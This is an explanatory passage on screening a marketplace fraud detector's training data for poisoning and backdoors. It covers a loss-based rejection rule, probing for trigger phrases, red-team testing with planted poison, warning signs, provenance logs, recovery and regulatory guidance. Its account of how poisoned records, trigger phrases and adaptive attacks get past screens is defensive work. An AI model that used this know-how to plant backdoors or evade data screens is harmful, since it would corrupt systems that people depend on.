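To check a message, the screen drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the spam filter's existing mail, half of it spam. It trained one filter on the 20 messages and another on those 20 plus the suspect message. It did this for five different draws and rejected the message if adding it significantly increased the average number of mistakes on the test messages.

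They tested the rule on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven versions of the broad attack, with 15 repetitions of each. The rule caught every attack message without flagging any ordinary spam. Adding an attack message reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in each test set. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so any cut-off between the two figures would have separated the attack messages from ordinary spam.

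These effects were visible because the training sets were small. One message has far more influence in a set of 20 than in a set of 10,000, which is also why ordinary spam could seem to do so much damage. The experiment was preliminary, and Nelson and colleagues planned to repeat it with larger test sets.

The rule missed targeted attacks because the email the attacker wanted to block had not yet arrived. The marketplace could partly compensate by adding likely targets, such as known counterfeits of the brands that fraudsters copy most, to its trusted test data, though it can't anticipate every target.

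The rule also requires a lot of training. Nelson and colleagues did not report how long it took, but their design needs ten training runs per message, or about five if every message is tested against the same five draws. For 100,000 listings, that is 500,000 runs a week, which is feasible for a simple word-counting filter but not for a large neural network. Checking only the 5,850 flagged listings takes about 29,000 runs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, later methods reduced the computation. (They call the rule "Region of Non-Interest", which is not its original name.)

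Testing whole accounts takes even fewer runs, about 200 for 40 accounts. It also avoids a weakness of testing records one at a time. If 250 poisoned records support the same backdoor, removing one barely changes the model's behaviour because the other 249 remain.

The comparison models need clean training data too. If 1% of the existing mail were poisoned, five draws of 20 messages would together have a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned message. A filter that is already damaged may not get much worse when it is trained on another attack message.

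This method usually misses backdoors, even with perfectly clean test data, because ordinary test records don't contain the trigger. If a clean detector classifies 9,700 of 10,000 verified listings correctly, a backdoored one may well do the same.

The marketplace can look for a backdoor by taking phrases that recur in flagged listings and adding each one to, say, 1,000 known frauds in the test data. If the detector normally catches 950 of them but only 100 with a certain phrase added, fraudsters can exploit that phrase.

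This doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Perhaps honest sellers write "original receipt included" more often than fraudsters do. The marketplace should fix the weakness either way, but suspend sellers only if it has other evidence against them.

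### Testing the screen

A screen that has found no poison for a month may be facing no attacks, or it may be missing them. To find out, the marketplace can plant poison of its own:

1. Copy a verified batch, the baseline and the screen to a separate system, so that the test poison can't reach the real model.
2. Add several kinds of poison in different amounts, such as false labels, reworded copies, trigger phrases, correctly labelled poison and a campaign spread over many weeks.
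3. Measure the detection rate for each kind and the false-positive rate for each group of sellers.
4. Repeat the test with an attacker who knows the rules.
5. Train the model on everything that passes and measure its behaviour.
6. Run the whole test again after every baseline update.

Separate detection rates for each type of attack matter because the overall rate can be high even when the screen misses one type completely. If the marketplace plants 900 copied listings and 100 with a trigger phrase, a screen that catches all the copies and none of the triggers has an overall detection rate of 90%. Small tests can also be misleading. If the screen catches all 100 examples of one attack, its true miss rate for that attack could still be as high as about 3%. Catching 300 out of 300 would lower that limit to about 1%.

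For the fourth step, someone other than the screen's designers should play the attacker, with access to the schema, thresholds and baseline. Vassilev and colleagues describe a group of researchers who got past 13 published defences by designing an attack for each, and who argue that testing against well-known attacks is not enough. Those defences were meant to protect trained models against misleading inputs, but the attacks on outlier tests described earlier suggest that data screens also need testing against attacks designed for them.

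Cinà and colleagues point out that a fully informed attacker is not always realistic, so the tester should also record how many accounts and listings the attack needed. A screen that an attacker can beat only with 500 established accounts may be good enough for a marketplace.

The fifth step requires training four models:

| Training data | Without the screen | With the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Normal performance | What the screen costs when nobody attacks |
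| With planted poison | Whether the attack works at all | The harm that remains |

Testers can easily forget the model trained on poisoned data without the screen. If the attack fails on that model, they learn little about the screen. The last model is necessary because a high detection rate doesn't guarantee safety, as the *TraceGuard* tests showed. Testers need to add the trigger to some test records, or they will miss the backdoor.

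People testing a screen should also count every kind of error. Nelson and colleagues tried a second defence, which chose the cut-offs between "legitimate", "unsure" and "spam" by training a filter on half the data and scoring the other half. Under the broad attack, the filter then never classified legitimate email as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail. Counting only the legitimate email classified as spam would have made the defence look successful.

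The screen needs regular retests because each baseline update changes the accepted region. NSA and its partners call for verification and validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. The marketplace should keep some planted records the same in every test so that it can compare results, and replace the others as new attacks appear.

### Signs that the screen is failing

Between tests, a few simple counts can reveal trouble:

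- Flags fall while one source grows. If weekly flags drop from 6,000 to 4,000 while a supplier's share of listings rises from 2% to 10%, the supplier may have sent unusually clean data, or its records may have shifted the baseline.
- More listings than usual score just below the threshold, which could mean that somebody has worked out where it is.
- Buyers complain more about listings that passed the screen.
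- Reviewers suddenly approve a much larger share of flagged listings. The screen may have got worse, or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely.
- A check that normally flags a few listings a day flags none for a week, perhaps because a software update broke it.

These signs can all have innocent causes. NSA and its partners suggest that gradual change is more likely to be natural drift, and abrupt, dramatic change an attack. That is a reasonable first guess, but the slow attacks described earlier look just like drift, so staff shouldn't dismiss an alarm only because the change was gradual.

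### Records of origin and undoing the damage

When the marketplace finds an attack, it needs to know which records came from the attacker and which models learned from them. For each listing, it should record:

- the seller, the linked accounts, the time of posting and the source of the label
- a hash of the raw listing, and the versions of the normalisation rules, schema and baseline that processed it
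- its anomaly scores, the screen's decision and the name of anyone who overruled it
- every dataset version and model that included it

NSA and its partners recommend keeping such histories in a signed, append-only database, which lets people add entries but not alter old ones unnoticed. Whoever changes a record signs the new version. If someone crops a photo, for example, the cropped version becomes a new entry with a note of the change. Before each training run, the developer verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer aborts the run and audits the whole database.

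Sometimes the first evidence of an attack is the model's own behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces an attack discovered in the finished model back to the malicious training records. Origin records then let staff find everything else from the same source, including data that looked harmless.

Suppose the marketplace discovers in week 30 that a group of accounts has been poisoning its data since week 12. Deleting their listings from the database does not change the model already in use. The marketplace could switch to the model from week 11, but that model was trained without any examples of fraud from the past four months. The marketplace may have to use the old model alongside extra manual checks while it trains a new one.

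Removing the bad accounts and retraining on the rest isn't enough either, because their listings were part of the baseline and affected which other listings passed. The marketplace has to restore the baseline from week 11, take out the bad source and screen the later batches again in order. This requires the original batches, including the listings the screen rejected. If the accounts also filed complaints, staff must recheck the labels those complaints produced.

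A system of voting models reduces the retraining needed. If the marketplace assigns each seller's listings to one of 250 groups, as described earlier, removing 40 accounts means retraining at most 40 of the 250 models. Retraining a large language model takes far more computation, so its developer should save copies of the model before adding each new source of data. Those copies help only if the bad source arrived late. If its documents were spread throughout training, the developer has to start again or try to repair the finished model.

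### What official guidance and law ask for

The US standards agency's voluntary taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues (current edition March 2025), lists data sanitisation, robust training and proof of origin among the defences against poisoning. According to the taxonomy, sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a relatively large part of the data, and targeted attacks are "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

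CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the joint guidance from NSA and its partners in May 2025. The guidance is mainly for defence contractors, US federal agencies, and operators of national security systems and critical infrastructure. NSA and its partners also recommend anomaly detection before training. They want buyers of data and models to consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that they know of no compromised data in what they supply, though this can't cover poisoned data that a supplier has failed to find.

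They consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods for filtering text from the web, and ask for a best effort instead. One suggestion is to trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. They advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist.

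NSA and its partners also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison so that the model "forgets" it. Later research, described above, shows that this can weaken slanted answers but does little against backdoors.

Unlike either US document, the EU AI Act is binding. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning. The article does not prescribe a screen or set a minimum detection rate.

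Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. This requirement could affect a screen that relies on last week's detector, since its mistakes can repeat from week to week, as with the honest smart rings described earlier.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the dates, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some biometric systems. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems connected with products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. The marketplace's fraud detector probably falls outside both groups.

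Systems on the market before those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union also added a rule that a high-risk system counts as satisfying Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under Regulation 2024/2847, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products, and meets certain conditions in that law.
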